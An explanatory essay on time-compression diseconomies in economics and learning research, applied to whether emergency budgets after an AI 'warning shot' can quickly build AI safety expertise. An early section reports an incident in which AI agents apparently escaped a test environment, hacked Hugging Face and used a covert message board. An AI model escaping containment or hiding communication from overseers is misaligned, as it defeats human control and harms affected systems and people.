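# Time-compression diseconomies: why expertise and organizational capability cannot be built at double speed by doubling the budget

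## Why some capabilities must be built over time rather than bought

Time-compression diseconomies are the losses that come from building something up in a hurry. A skilled workforce or know-how that took ten years to develop will often cost more, or turn out worse, when built in two. Dierickx and Cool named the effect in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* (1989), where they wanted to explain why firms find it hard to copy a successful rival. Software engineers have a similar rule of thumb, Brooks's law, which holds that adding people to a late project makes it later. Economists have long asked a related question, whether doubling a research budget doubles the research.

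The same idea matters for AI safety, the effort to find and reduce the dangers that AI systems pose. Some people in the field hope that attention and money will come once something goes visibly wrong. If governments then offered safety researchers as much money as they could spend, could the money make up for the years before it came?

### Warning shots

A warning shot is an AI incident serious enough to alert governments and the public to a larger danger, but mild enough that they can still act. In July 2026 the public learned that agents at OpenAI (AI systems that carry out a series of actions towards a goal with little human help) had escaped a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts machine learning tools. OpenAI has since called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and "for the world", according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a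 ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*.

Higgins (2026) reads the event differently in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, arguing that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents and that they followed a logical path to an outside server. After a Microsoft chatbot misbehaved in 2023, the essayist Gwern made the general point that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation" (quoted by a commenter on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*). By definition, nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so a sceptic can always dismiss it as a minor bug. The money therefore depends on one interpretation being accepted, which can also take time.

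A useful warning also has to come early enough. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* distinguishes extinction from an earlier point of no return, which people might pass without noticing. The time available for building is the time between the warning and that point. A larger budget does not lengthen it, though a halt to AI development might.

On 24 October, after the incidents of 2026, the British government announced a further £120 million for its AI Security Institute, which tests the most powerful models before release, and £100 million to set up a national AI Biosecurity Lab (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). These sums are far from unlimited, but whether money can buy such capabilities is now a practical question.

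Money spent on AI safety capacity would have to produce trained people, tested methods, secure facilities and working relations with the companies that build the models. This capacity includes both expertise, the skill and judgement that one person gains through long practice, and organizational capability, which is what a group can reliably do together beyond its members' individual skills. The aftermath of the Hugging Face attack gives an example of both. OpenAI let a team from two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, see limited records for six days. In that time, according to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, the team found that about 1,200 agents had used a covert message board. Both groups, and whatever their members knew about reading the records of AI agents, existed before the attack. Policy seems to work in a similar way.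 *Warning shots for AI existential risk* observes that crises create opportunities for new policy, and that the proposals taken up are often ones that somebody had ready.

### Assets that no market sells

Dierickx and Cool were answering the management scholar Jay Barney, who had argued in 1986 that firms acquire the resources they need in "strategic factor markets." Where such a market works well, the price of a resource comes close to what the resource will earn, so the buyer gains nothing special by owning it. A firm does better only if it knows more than the other bidders about the resource's future value or gets lucky.

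Dierickx and Cool accept Barney's argument for resources that are on sale, but they object that he assumed a firm can buy everything it needs. A business school known for teaching cannot buy a reputation for research, and neither can a scholar. A firm has to cultivate its dealers' loyalty and earn its customers' trust through a history of honest dealing. They quote the economist Kenneth Arrow, who said that if you have to buy trust, "you already have some doubts about what you've bought".

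They give two kinds of reason why such assets aren't traded. Sometimes nobody has a clear property right in the asset, or nobody can track its use, so a seller has nothing to transfer. Sometimes the asset is too specific to the firm that developed it. A firm can hire people at the market wage, but they learn about its particular machines, customers and habits on the job, and most of that knowledge is of little use to a rival. Similarly, a firm can license a particular technology, but nobody sells the ability to keep producing new ones.

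A rich buyer can get around this by hiring away a whole team or taking over the organization that has the capability. That may be enough for a firm, but it achieves much less for a country or field that wants more AI safety research in total, because a researcher who moves from one safety group to another doesn't change the number of safety researchers.

Whoever lacks an asset of this kind has to accumulate it, by following a consistent set of policies over some period.

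### The bathtub

Dierickx and Cool explain accumulation with a bathtub. The stock is the water level at a given moment, and the flows are the water running in through the tap and out through a leak. For a research organization, the stock is know-how, the tap is current spending on research, and the leak is know-how going out of date. The organization can change its spending quickly, but its know-how takes time to change.

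This year's spending explains little about a firm's success this year. It enters the current accounts only as a cost, while the firm's competitive position depends on the stocks of expertise and capability it has already accumulated. Confusing these stocks with the flows that build them has been blamed for a good deal of the contradictory research on why some firms outperform others. A government's budget announcement likewise describes planned spending and gives almost no information about how many competent evaluators the country has that week.

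So far, the bathtub analogy explains why a late starter is behind, but not why one with more money should stay behind. In a plain tub, twice the flow for half the time brings in the same amount of water, and slightly more remains at the end because there has been less time for it to leak. If know-how accumulated this way, a government could respond to a warning by spending faster and catch up at no extra cost.

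### The cost of haste

Time-compression diseconomies are the reason to doubt that doubling a budget builds a capability twice as fast. In Dierickx and Cool's definition for research, maintaining a given rate of spending over some interval adds more to the stock of know-how than maintaining twice that rate over half the interval. If one laboratory spends 10 million dollars a year for six years and another spends 20 million a year for three, both spend 60 million, but the first gains more know-how.

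They attribute time-compression diseconomies to the law of diminishing returns. When one input stays fixed and another keeps growing, each further addition achieves less, and here the fixed input is time. They see the same mechanism in the theory of capital investment, where convex adjustment costs mean that the faster a firm expands its plant, the more each additional unit of expansion costs. They give the example of MBA students, who may not learn as much in one year as in two, even if the school doubles every input except time.

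Their best-known illustration is a joke in which an American visitor asks a British lord how he got such a gorgeous lawn. The lord mentions soil, seed, fertilizer, watering and mowing, and the visitor is sure he can manage them all. The lord says there is nothing to it, as long as one keeps it up for five centuries.

Under the definition of time-compression diseconomies, a hurried programme gets less for the same total outlay, but spending three or five times as much might still build the same stock on time. The lawn is a harder case, because no amount of money could produce it by next summer. If AI safety capacity is like the research programme in the definition, an emergency budget would be wasteful but might still work. If parts of it are like the lawn, no budget would be enough to build those parts on time.

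The 1989 article has no data of its own to settle this, and its statement about MBA students is a plausible guess. For research spending, it cites work from the late 1960s by the economists F. M. Scherer and Edwin Mansfield that seemed to support the effect. It adds that crash programmes, which spend far above the ordinary rate to finish sooner, are typically less effective than slower ones.

### Four other obstacles to a late start

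Time-compression diseconomies are one of five properties that, according to Dierickx and Cool, determine how hard it is for a firm to reproduce a rival's stock of assets. In AI safety, the target is not a rival but the field that would have existed if spending had started earlier, and the other four properties apply to it about as well.

Asset mass efficiencies occur when having a large stock of an asset makes it easier to add more. Firms that already know a lot are often better placed to make the next breakthrough, and some stocks hardly grow until they reach a critical mass, so late starters build slowly at first. By this reasoning, British funding for the existing AI Security Institute should produce results sooner than funding for the new biosecurity laboratory, which must first be set up as an organization.

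Interconnectedness means that the growth of one stock depends on the level of another. Dierickx and Cool give the example of a manufacturer whose new products originate in customers' requests. Without an extensive service network, it hears fewer requests, and its technical know-how grows more slowly. A new safety team might have excellent researchers but make little progress because no AI company trusts it with access to unreleased models. The team would have to build that trust before its research could speed up, so the two delays would add up.

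Asset erosion is the loss of capability as know-how goes out of date and people forget. Part of every year's spending therefore only replaces losses, and a field that lets its skills lapse between periods of alarm has to pay to rebuild them. Erosion also helps latecomers, because the faster a capability decays, the less remains of what early starters built. AI safety may be partly like this, to the extent that methods for testing one generation of models stop working on the next.

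Causal ambiguity means not knowing what produces the stock. Even the people who have the stock may be unable to say what went into it, and a newcomer then has no method to copy. Dierickx and Cool describe drug research as a room full of slot machines in which few players hit the jackpot. A big budget helps by buying more pulls, but the odds on each machine depend on the stocks the player already has.

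In a footnote to the list, they say that many processes of accumulation do not have the five properties. Later evidence supports this, at least for heavy industry. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida (2018), in *Time compression (dis)economies*, estimated that only 12 percent of 459 oil and gas investment projects would have cost more if the firms had gone faster. Being a kind of accumulation is therefore not enough to show that safety research is hard to speed up. That claim needs evidence for each ingredient of the research, and some ingredients, such as office space, will probably be easy to buy quickly.

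### Barney's reply

Barney (1989) replied in the same issue of the journal with *Asset Stocks and Sustained Competitive Advantage*, arguing that the distinction between stocks and flows extends his theory and does not limit it. Building an asset over many years has a cost, just as buying one does, and an analyst can compare that cost with the value of what the asset makes possible. Dierickx and Cool had already granted much of this in a footnote to their article. They wrote there that his argument about competition for resources carries over in a straightforward way from buying to building, and that nobody should read their paper as a recipe for creating an advantage. They also published a short rejoinder, *Asset Stock Accumulation and the Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, next to his comment. More than twenty years later, Maritan and Peteraf (2011), in *Building a Bridge Between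 Resource Acquisition and Resource Accumulation*, were still working on how to join the two views.

Barney's framing turns whether money can make up for lost time into a question about price. Capacity that costs five times as much after a warning could still be worth buying if it prevented a catastrophe, so time-compression diseconomies are a reason to spend earlier, not a reason to reject an emergency budget. Barney's 1986 theory gives another reason to spend earlier, which is that an asset is cheap only while other bidders underrate it. After a warning shot, they all learn at once what safety expertise is worth, and the price of whatever part of it is for sale will presumably rise the same month.

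### Where the delay comes from

The term "diminishing returns" describes a pattern but doesn't explain its cause. In *Diseconomies of Time Compression*, Costa, Cool and Dierickx (2018) attributed the effect to the way accumulation depends on time, and simulated the productivity of the process, its cycle time and the limits on how much it can absorb.

Four mechanisms seem to matter most in limiting how quickly money can build expertise and organizational capability. The most direct is that people may learn less from experience when it comes faster. *The origins of time compression diseconomies* (Srikanth, Anand and Stan, 2021) found that British fertility clinics had lower success rates if they had accumulated their experience more quickly. Second, newcomers need the attention of experienced colleagues, whose number money cannot quickly increase. Third, some research steps cannot begin until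 the results of earlier ones are in. Fourth, the supply of trained people when the need arises depends on who started training years before, so a sudden budget increase may go largely into higher pay for the same few people.

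## How cost rises as the schedule is shortened

Dierickx and Cool defined time-compression diseconomies in words, so their definition doesn't specify how much a shorter schedule raises costs. A formula can give a figure and show what it depends on.

Let s be the rate of spending as a multiple of some ordinary rate. Suppose that a year of spending at rate s adds s^a to the stock, where a is a fixed number, so that a year at the ordinary rate adds one unit. If a equals 1, the stock grows in proportion to spending, and a shorter schedule costs nothing extra. If a is below 1, each extra pound adds less than the one before. The examples below use a = 0.5 to keep the arithmetic simple, not as an estimate for any real field.

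With a = 0.5, doubling the spending rate multiplies the yearly gain in know-how by 1.41, the square root of 2. In the earlier example of two laboratories, the hurried one spends at twice the rate for half as long, so it ends up with 71 percent of the other's know-how.

A government that needs a particular capability will want to know how long it takes to build a stock of size W. The answer is

T = W / s^a

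Doubling the spending rate cuts the time only to 71 percent of the original. To halve the time, the government has to double the yearly gain, which takes four times the spending rate. It pays that rate for half as long, so the total cost doubles.

These results depend heavily on a:

| Value of a | Stock built at twice the rate in half the time | Time needed at twice the rate | Rate needed to halve the time | Total cost of halving the time |
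|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 93% | 54% | 2.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 0.7 | 81% | 62% | 2.7 times | 1.35 times |
| 0.5 | 71% | 71% | 4 times | 2 times |
| 0.3 | 62% | 81% | 10 times | 5 times |

If the rate of progress is proportional to the rate of spending raised to the power 0.9, halving the time raises total cost by about 8%, which a government in an emergency would hardly notice. If the exponent is 0.3, halving the time makes the total cost about five times as high.

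### The part that money cannot shorten

Even at a = 0.3, the formula implies that enough money can shorten the wait as far as anyone likes. That is unrealistic where some steps cannot begin until others have finished. A second term allows for this:

T = F + W / s^a

Here F is the time that no amount of money can remove. An illustrative programme lasts five years at the ordinary rate, of which two are fixed and three are compressible. Doubling the yearly budget shortens the three years to 2.1, so the programme takes 4.1 years, a saving of less than eleven months.

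To finish in two and a half years, the managers have to fit three years of compressible work into six months. They need six times the yearly gain, which takes 36 times the ordinary rate of spending, so the compressible part costs six times as much in total. Without the fixed part, halving the time took only four times the ordinary rate. No budget can bring this programme below two years. The British lord's lawn is an extreme case because F makes up nearly all of the five centuries.

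### The leak

Know-how also goes out of date. If a stock K loses a share d each year, it grows by s^a − dK a year, where s is the rate of spending. At a steady rate, the stock approaches a ceiling of s^a / d, where all the spending goes to replacing losses. With an illustrative loss of 20 percent a year and a = 0.5, the ordinary rate of spending (s = 1) can sustain at most five units, and doubling it raises the ceiling only to 7.1. Holding ten units takes four times the ordinary rate, permanently. If spending stops, half the stock is gone in about three and a half years.

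With a leak, a programme can also be too slow, because a slow programme spends more of its budget replacing what it has lost. With a = 0.5 and a 20 percent leak, a programme with steady spending reaches a given stock most cheaply in about 6.3 years. Taking twelve years costs about 18 percent more than that, taking three years costs about 20 percent more, and taking one year costs two and a half times as much.

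Plotting total cost against duration gives a time-cost curve, which is U-shaped in this example. The duration at the bottom of the U is the least-cost schedule.

### Adjustment costs

Dierickx and Cool cited a parallel in investment theory, which has its own formula for convex adjustment costs. In a simple version, adding I units of plant in a year costs I + (c/2)I². The first term is the purchase price, and the second covers costs such as installation, disruption and training, scaled by the constant c. Building K units evenly over T years then costs K + cK²/(2T).

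The second term doubles when the time halves, as total cost does in the accumulation formula with a = 0.5. Without a leak, that formula is in effect an adjustment cost with no purchase price, so it implausibly implies that a patient enough government could build any stock for almost nothing. Adding a purchase price corrects this. It also means that shortening the schedule raises total cost by a smaller proportion, because the purchase price is the same at every speed.

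Bernstein and Nadiri applied the theory to research and development (R&D). They treated the results of R&D as a capital stock, like physical plant, and measured the adjustment costs of both.

### Early estimates for industrial research

The usual measure of the cost of haste is the elasticity of cost with respect to time. In the form used here, it is the percentage by which total cost rises when the duration falls by one percent:

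−(dC/dT) × (T/C)

A positive value means that haste raises the cost, and a negative value means that haste lowers it.

For the formula without a fixed part, the elasticity is (1 − a)/a, which is 1 when a is 0.5. With a fixed part, the elasticity grows as the schedule shortens. In the five-year programme, the elasticity of the compressible cost is 1.7 at the ordinary duration and 5 at two and a half years. An elasticity measured near the ordinary duration can therefore badly understate the cost of halving the schedule.

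Scherer, one of the two economists whose work on research spending Dierickx and Cool cited, contributed mostly theory. In *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (1966), he called measurement "exceptionally difficult" because nobody can repeat a research project under controlled conditions at a different speed. He instead calculated the expected time-cost curve under simple assumptions.

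In his model, a team has many possible approaches to a problem, as Thomas Edison did when he reportedly tried 1,600 materials for the filament of his electric lamp. Each approach has the same small chance of success, costs the same and takes one period, and the team needs only one success. If it has ten approaches with a 20 percent chance each, the chance that at least one works is 89 percent. The team can try all ten at once, pay for ten attempts and know the result after one period. Or it can try them one at a time and stop at the first success, which may take ten periods but on average costs only about four and a half attempts.

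So shortening the schedule more than doubles the expected cost, even though spending within each attempt has no diminishing returns and people do not get in each other's way. The extra money pays for attempts that an earlier success would have made unnecessary. Uncertainty is thus a separate cause of time-compression diseconomies.

The cost penalty for shortening the schedule is fairly mild in Scherer's calculations. Doing all the work in one period instead of spreading it over 25 multiplied the expected cost by about 4.3 if the team wanted a 99 percent chance of success, by 3 for a 95 percent chance, and by only 1.4 for a 50 percent chance. The accumulation formula with a = 0.5 would multiply it by 25. Averaged over the range, Scherer's figures correspond to elasticities between about 0.1 and 0.45. However, no amount of money in his model makes an attempt take less than one period.

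Scherer then relaxed the assumptions. If a team learns from each attempt which approach to try next, working in sequence saves even more money, because a team that runs every approach at once has to choose them before it has learned anything. When one organization runs many approaches at the same time, he thought, they tend to follow the narrow line its leaders favour and may miss a promising unconventional one. But people who work side by side can exchange ideas and share specialized equipment, so he allowed that the curve might "bend back upward" at long durations, though he doubted that cost would rise with time along the whole curve. He wrote that there was little evidence to settle the question.

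In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011), Scherer recalled that the 1966 calculations had convinced him that there was a trade-off between time and cost. His 1967 models of competition between firms assumed this trade-off, so they are not independent evidence for it.

In *The Anatomy of the Product-Innovation Process*, Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) asked how much sooner a firm could bring a product to market by spending more, and remarked that there was little or no information on such questions outside a few areas. They presented time-cost curves for 29 product innovations. In a companion chapter, *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision* (1971), they analysed why the elasticity of cost with respect to time differed between projects and how far firms had overlapped the stages of development. They also compared actual project durations with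 those that would have been most profitable.

That comparison is only as reliable as the managers' estimates. A manager who has run a project once, at one speed, can only guess what it would have cost at another. The guess may be well informed, but managers who believe that haste is expensive will tend to produce curves that reflect that belief.

*Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, an article on technology transfer, found similar curves for twenty projects in which firms set up factories abroad with American technology. The elasticities were higher for large projects and for technology that nobody had yet used commercially. The sample is small, but the second result fits Scherer's account, in which haste raises costs because people do not yet know what will work.

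### Projects that would be cheaper if they were faster

Scherer and M. J. Peck had drawn the time-cost curve in a 1962 book on weapons development, following a suggestion they heard at Bell Telephone Laboratories. According to Scherer, General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, insisted at a meeting that there was no trade-off between time and cost and that the quickest approach was also the cheapest.

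Peck and Scherer's curve already allowed for his view. At long durations, it shows cost rising with time, which they called the overhead effect. A project has to pay for management, buildings and idle staff every month, so the total overhead grows with the project's length. Planning methods from the same period make this effect easy to overlook. Kelley and Walker (1959), in *Critical Path Planning & Scheduling*, described a way to find the cheapest schedule for each possible completion date, but they minimized only direct cost. Finding the least-cost schedule for the whole project requires adding the overheads.

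Suppose the five-year programme, with its two fixed years, also has annual running costs equal to the ordinary rate of spending. The cheapest schedule is then five years, at 8 units. Schedules of eight years and three and a half years each cost 9.5 units. Shortening the schedule therefore saves money down to five years and adds cost below that, so people who studied different schedules could reach opposite conclusions about whether haste saves money.

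On this view, time-compression diseconomies begin only when a project runs faster than its least-cost schedule. The strongest evidence that many real projects run slower than that schedule comes from Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida, who estimated the elasticity of cost with respect to time for 459 oil and gas investment projects carried out worldwide between 1997 and 2010. About 88 percent of the elasticities were negative, which means that going faster would have lowered the cost. Finishing an average project one month sooner would have saved $6.3 million.

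This result is harder to reconcile with the theory than it may look. Peck and Scherer's rule was that a project should go faster until the cost of saving one more month equals what that month is worth. Since finishing early brings in revenue sooner and is nearly always worth something, a well-run firm should choose a schedule somewhat shorter than the least-cost one. Nearly every project should then show time-compression diseconomies at the speed its managers chose. If only 12 percent do, most of these firms could have built for less and earned revenue sooner by going faster.

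One possible reason is that many firms are simply not good at building quickly. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida describe the pattern as time inefficiency, and they found that experienced management, R&D investment and firm size went with greater efficiency, as did economic development and political stability. Ten years earlier, with Bernard Yeung, they had studied what speed is worth to a firm. Pacheco-De-Almeida, Hawk and Yeung (2008), in *Speed and Tobin's Q*, estimated that investing a month faster than the industry norm raised a firm's market value by 214.3 million dollars on average, when the speed came from the firm's own capabilities. (Tobin's Q is the ratio of a firm's market value to the cost of replacing its assets.)

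An inefficient firm's costs lie above its time-cost curve, so it can reduce both cost and time by managing better. Scherer retells an example of this by the economist Richard Nelson, in which an air force wants a new fighter aircraft. A prototype costs 10 million dollars, takes 20 months, and shows whether the design is good or poor. The design has a 40 percent chance of being good, in which case it needs another 50 million dollars and 20 months. A poor design needs 100 million and 50 months.

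With one prototype, the air force should expect to pay 90 million dollars and wait 58 months. If it builds two at once and develops the better one, it should expect to pay 88 million dollars and wait 50.8 months, saving both time and money. Scherer pointed out that Nelson had left out a third option, building prototypes one at a time and dropping the poor ones. With up to three in sequence, the expected cost falls to 80.4 million dollars, but the expected wait rises to 65.7 months. Compared with that plan, building two at once saves an expected 14.9 months but costs 7.6 million dollars more.

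The other possible reason is that the estimates partly reflect problems that arose during the projects. A project that runs into bad ground, a strike or a failed contractor will finish late and over budget, so long duration and high cost go together even if deliberately hurrying would have been expensive. The 459 schedules were not assigned at random, so any estimate has to separate the cost of slowness itself from the cost of problems that also caused delay. That is difficult in any industry, and it gives some reason to treat the 88 percent as an upper estimate.

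Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida conclude that time-compression diseconomies exist but are less common than the literature assumes. The U-shaped curve makes their evidence compatible with Scherer's calculations. But if nobody knows where the least-cost schedule lies, one can explain any result by assuming that the project was on whichever side of it fits the theory. The theory can be tested only when someone estimates the least-cost schedule independently, as software engineers do when they work out a "nominal schedule" and a limit on how far below it a team can go.

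### From oil fields to expertise

Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida's results probably apply best to the parts of AI safety capacity that resemble an industrial project, such as secure buildings and computing equipment. Hiring rules and slow procurement may also make a safety institute take much longer than the schedule that would cost least, in which case it could cut the first few months without adding cost.

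Expertise probably behaves differently, for several reasons. An oil company can buy steel, equipment and construction services from firms that already supply them, but Dierickx and Cool's argument concerns assets that nobody sells. Much of safety research also has the kind of uncertainty that Scherer modelled, with many possible approaches and no assurance that any of them will work. Evidence from the factories in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs* suggests that haste costs more when the technology is new.

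Cost also depends on the size of the acceleration. In the 2008 paper, a month was about 5 percent of the normal duration, so a typical investment took around 20 months. An estimate of what happens when a firm saves one month in 20 gives little guidance on what happens when a government tries to do ten years' work in two. Even if most safety organizations now work too slowly to minimize cost, a crash programme could overshoot the least-cost schedule and cost far more than the minimum.

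The firms that benefited from speed did so also because of their own capabilities, and experienced management was associated with greater efficiency. Management experience is itself a stock, and a new organization lacks it even with a large budget. It may therefore be unable to build as quickly and cheaply as an established one, even where the technology allows it.

Shortening a schedule can also reduce quality. An oil company can specify a plant's capacity in advance and check that the contractor has delivered it, so the costs of building at different speeds are for roughly the same product. A training programme, however, can produce the planned number of AI evaluators on time and within budget while each of them knows less than a slower programme would have taught. Budgets and completion dates alone would not reveal this diseconomy, so a researcher has to measure what people can do after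 learning at different speeds, as Srikanth and colleagues did with the success rates of fertility clinics.

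## Whether experience gained faster teaches less

Psychologists can test what Dierickx and Cool could only guess about their MBA students by giving two groups the same hours of study and spreading the hours differently. People usually remember more when they divide a fixed amount of study into separate sessions than when they do it all at once, which is known as the spacing effect.

*Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks* (Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues, 2006) pooled several hundred such experiments. Learners recalled about 47 percent of the material after spaced study and 37 percent after the same amount of study in one block. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Distribution of Practice Effect* (Donovan and Radosevich, 1999), which also covered motor skills, found an average advantage for spacing of 0.46 standard deviations, so the typical learner in a spaced group did better than about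 two thirds of those who practiced in one block.

The advantage of spacing out practice shrank as the tasks became more complex, so the average may not apply to something as complicated as research. But spacing does help with at least one professional skill. Moulton and colleagues (2006), in *Teaching Surgical Skills*, taught 38 junior surgeons to join tiny blood vessels in four sessions, either all on one day or one a week. A month later, the surgeons who had trained weekly did better on most measures.

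Spacing out study sessions takes fairly little calendar time. In *Spacing Effects in Learning* (2008), Cepeda and colleagues taught obscure facts to more than 1,300 people in two sessions, up to three and a half months apart, and tested them up to a year later. The best gap between sessions grew with the time until the test, but it was only about three weeks even when the test was almost a year away. Learners can study other subjects between sessions, so a well-planned year of training could space out nearly everything in it. The spacing effect is therefore a good reason not to compress a course into two weeks, but it gives only weak support to the idea that training must take a decade.

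### Hours needed and years needed

The better-known argument that expertise takes a decade concerns practice. In *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (1993), Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer studied violinists at a music academy in West Berlin. The best had practised for more than 10,000 hours on average by the age of 20. The paper defined deliberate practice as effortful work designed to improve performance, and claimed that people can sustain only about four hours of it a day.

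This claim combines the hours a skill needs with the hours a person can use in a day. The best violinists practised alone for about 24 hours a week, and at that rate 10,000 hours take eight years. Money can help people who practise less than they usefully could. A trainee who manages 12 hours a week because of a second job could reach 24 with a stipend and would then need half as many years, but a larger stipend would not shorten the training further.

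The evidence for the limit is thin. It comes mostly from what a few dozen musicians reported doing, and nobody tested the limit by assigning some of them to practise for seven hours a day.

Researchers have disagreed more sharply about how much hours of practice matter. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions*, combined 88 studies and found that practice explained about a quarter of the differences in performance between people in games, about a fifth in music and sports, around 4 percent in education, and 1 percent or less in the professions. Ericsson replied that many of these studies had counted activities that did not meet his definition of deliberate practice, and in a 2019 re-analysis he and Harwell found a much larger share.

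Professionals still need training, despite the low figure for the professions. If every doctor in a sample has trained for about the same number of hours, the hours cannot explain why some are better than others, even though none of them could have done the job untrained. The later work does undermine the idea of a standard number of hours. Gobet and Campitelli (2007), in *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness, and Starting Age in Chess*, found that one player had become a master after about 3,000 hours and another had needed more than 23,000. At 24 hours a week, the first would take about two and a half years and the second about nineteen. An emergency training programme could save a lot of time by choosing fast learners, if it could recognize them in advance.

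Learners also cannot control how quickly they gain some kinds of experience. A doctor sees a rare disease only when a patient has it, and someone who wants to test several generations of AI models has to wait for companies to build them.

### The fertility clinics

For organizations, the most direct evidence comes from in vitro fertilization (IVF) clinics in Britain. Srikanth and colleagues compared how quickly these clinics gained experience with how much their success rates improved. Clinics that grew slowly improved more with each addition to their experience than the fastest-growing clinics did.

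The comparison is per unit of experience, so an organization that learns less from each unit can still learn more by a given date. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two clinics have each treated 100 patients. The slow one treats 150 more a year, and its success rate rises three percentage points each time its total doubles. The fast one treats 450 more a year but gains only two points per doubling. After two years, the fast clinic has treated 1,000 patients and gained 6.6 points, while the slow one has treated 400 and gained 6. The slow clinic will have gained 10 points when it reaches 1,000 patients, but that takes six years. In this example, the fast clinic learns less from the same number of patients, but anyone who needs a good clinic in two years should still choose it.

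Srikanth and colleagues propose "differential learning rates" as the cause. An IVF treatment depends on several kinds of specialist, and an embryologist who repeats a procedure every day may improve faster than the coordination between the laboratory and the doctors. Rapid growth would then leave coordination further behind. Two of their results fit this explanation. The penalty for speed was larger at clinics that mainly treated complex cases, where specialists presumably have more to work out together, and smaller at clinics that employed an integrator, a person whose job is to coordinate the specialists. A clinic can hire an integrator, so money can reduce this penalty.

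Avoiding complex cases would be a poor remedy. According to *Selection at the Gate*, another study of British fertility clinics, those that accepted difficult patients had steeper learning curves than those that picked promising ones, and their success rates gradually caught up. The study attributes this to experimenting, communication between staff and recording new knowledge. These activities take staff time, which a fast-growing clinic is likely to be short of.

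### Whether speed caused the difference

The clinics' growth rates were not randomly assigned. A clinic with excellent results attracts patients and grows quickly, but it also has less room to improve, so its learning curve would look shallow even if growing quickly did not impair learning. Fast growth may also bring in a different mix of patients or happen under owners who care more about volume.

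American IVF clinics provide a partial test, because some of them grew after a chain bought them. *Getting Down to Business* studies the period from 2004 to 2018, when the share of clinics belonging to a chain rose from 5 to 20 percent. It compares clinics before and after a chain bought them with clinics that stayed independent, which removes fixed differences between the two groups. After the purchase, clinics carried out 27.2 percent more IVF cycles, and live births per transfer rose by 13.6 percent. The Cato Institute's (2023) summary of this research reports no evidence that the chains had selected easier patients or bought clinics that were already improving.

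So growth does not always harm quality. These clinics transferred fewer embryos at a time and did more genetic testing of embryos before transfer, and clinics that joined better chains improved more. This suggests that the chains supplied methods they already had, so the clinics did not have to learn everything from their own patients. If so, the American result is compatible with the British one, because an organization can grow and improve at the same time when another has already done the learning. A new safety institute could also learn from an established one, but only methods that somebody has already developed.

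### Japanese companies in China

Foreign expansion offers a second test. *Time compression diseconomies in foreign expansion* (Jiang, Beamish and Makino, 2014) examined how quickly firms set up further subsidiaries after entering a country, on the premise that companies learn to operate abroad mainly by doing it. Subsidiaries that followed quickly were less likely to survive. This effect was stronger in uncertain environments and where a firm had few others to learn from, so early movers in a market were less likely to make a profit if they expanded fast.

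An earlier article for managers, Ivey Business Journal's *Japanese Expansion in China*, gives figures for 1,887 subsidiaries that Japanese firms founded after their first entry into China. It divides them into four groups of about equal size:

| Time since an earlier entry | Subsidiaries later dissolved |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 month | More than 40% |
| 1 to 7 months | About 32% |
| 7 to 27 months | 22% |
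| 27 months or more | 17% |

Half of these subsidiaries followed an earlier one within about seven months, which left their parent companies little time to learn from it. Sales growth over the first five years was lowest in the fastest group, highest for gaps of 7 to 27 months, and lower again for longer gaps, so waiting too long could also hurt growth.

The percentages are unadjusted, and age alone could explain some of the pattern. Subsidiaries founded after a long wait tend to be younger, so they have had fewer years to fail. If firms closed 5 percent of their subsidiaries every year regardless of pace, about 40 percent of those founded ten years ago would be gone, but only 19 percent of those founded four years ago. An age difference of six years could produce nearly the whole gap. The real age difference was almost certainly smaller, because more than half of all Japanese subsidiaries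 in China dated from 1995 or later and the data end in 2001.

Firms that first entered through a joint venture also expanded sooner, and joint ventures may end for reasons unrelated to speed. A company that opens three offices in one month may later merge them into one, which would count as two closures without being a failure. However, larger and more experienced firms also tended to expand faster, and one would expect their subsidiaries to last longer.

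The 2014 study is not independent confirmation, since Ivey Business School's *Japanese Foreign Direct Investment Article Abstracts* (2023) lists both among publications that use the same Japanese survey data. Studies of other samples reached different results. *The Interplay between Speed and Competitive Risks on International performance* (2007) found that rapid expansion helped Korean firms in countries where they could be early movers, almost the opposite of the Japanese result. Jiang, Xiong and Ding, in *To wait or not to wait*, surveyed managers of multinational companies in China and concluded that faster expansion improved performance. But a survey of companies still operating there leaves out those that expanded too fast and withdrew.

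The broadest evidence shows almost no relationship between how quickly young firms go abroad and how well they later perform. Across 15 samples with 3,230 observations of firms no more than ten years old, Fariborzi, Verbeke and Steel (2025) found in *Early Internationalization* a correlation of 0.026, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.026 to 0.077. They still argue that rapid entry can reduce performance, because adapting to local conditions takes time. Studies may disagree partly because they measure speed differently, since a young firm's first sale abroad is a different event from an established firm's fifth factory in China.

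Profit and survival are also poor measures of learning. A firm that expands quickly may learn less and still earn more, because it reaches customers before its rivals do. The clinics' success rates measure capability more directly, so they deserve more weight here than the subsidiaries' results.

### Why late starters learn slowly

*Absorptive Capacity* by Cohen and Levinthal (1990) offers a likely explanation for what Dierickx and Cool called asset mass efficiencies, the advantage of already having a large stock. Absorptive capacity is the ability to recognize the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it, and it depends mainly on what the organization already knows about related subjects. A chemist can learn a great deal from a new chemistry paper in an hour, while a beginner may need a year of study before the paper is useful.

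As a result, organizations learn different amounts from the same information. Suppose that an organization's know-how grows by 30 percent a year because each year's learning builds on the last. A late starter with a quarter of the leader's know-how would need more than five years to reach the leader's present level, and by then the leader would have advanced further. Cohen and Levinthal argued that a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never catch up, because it can no longer tell which new developments matter.

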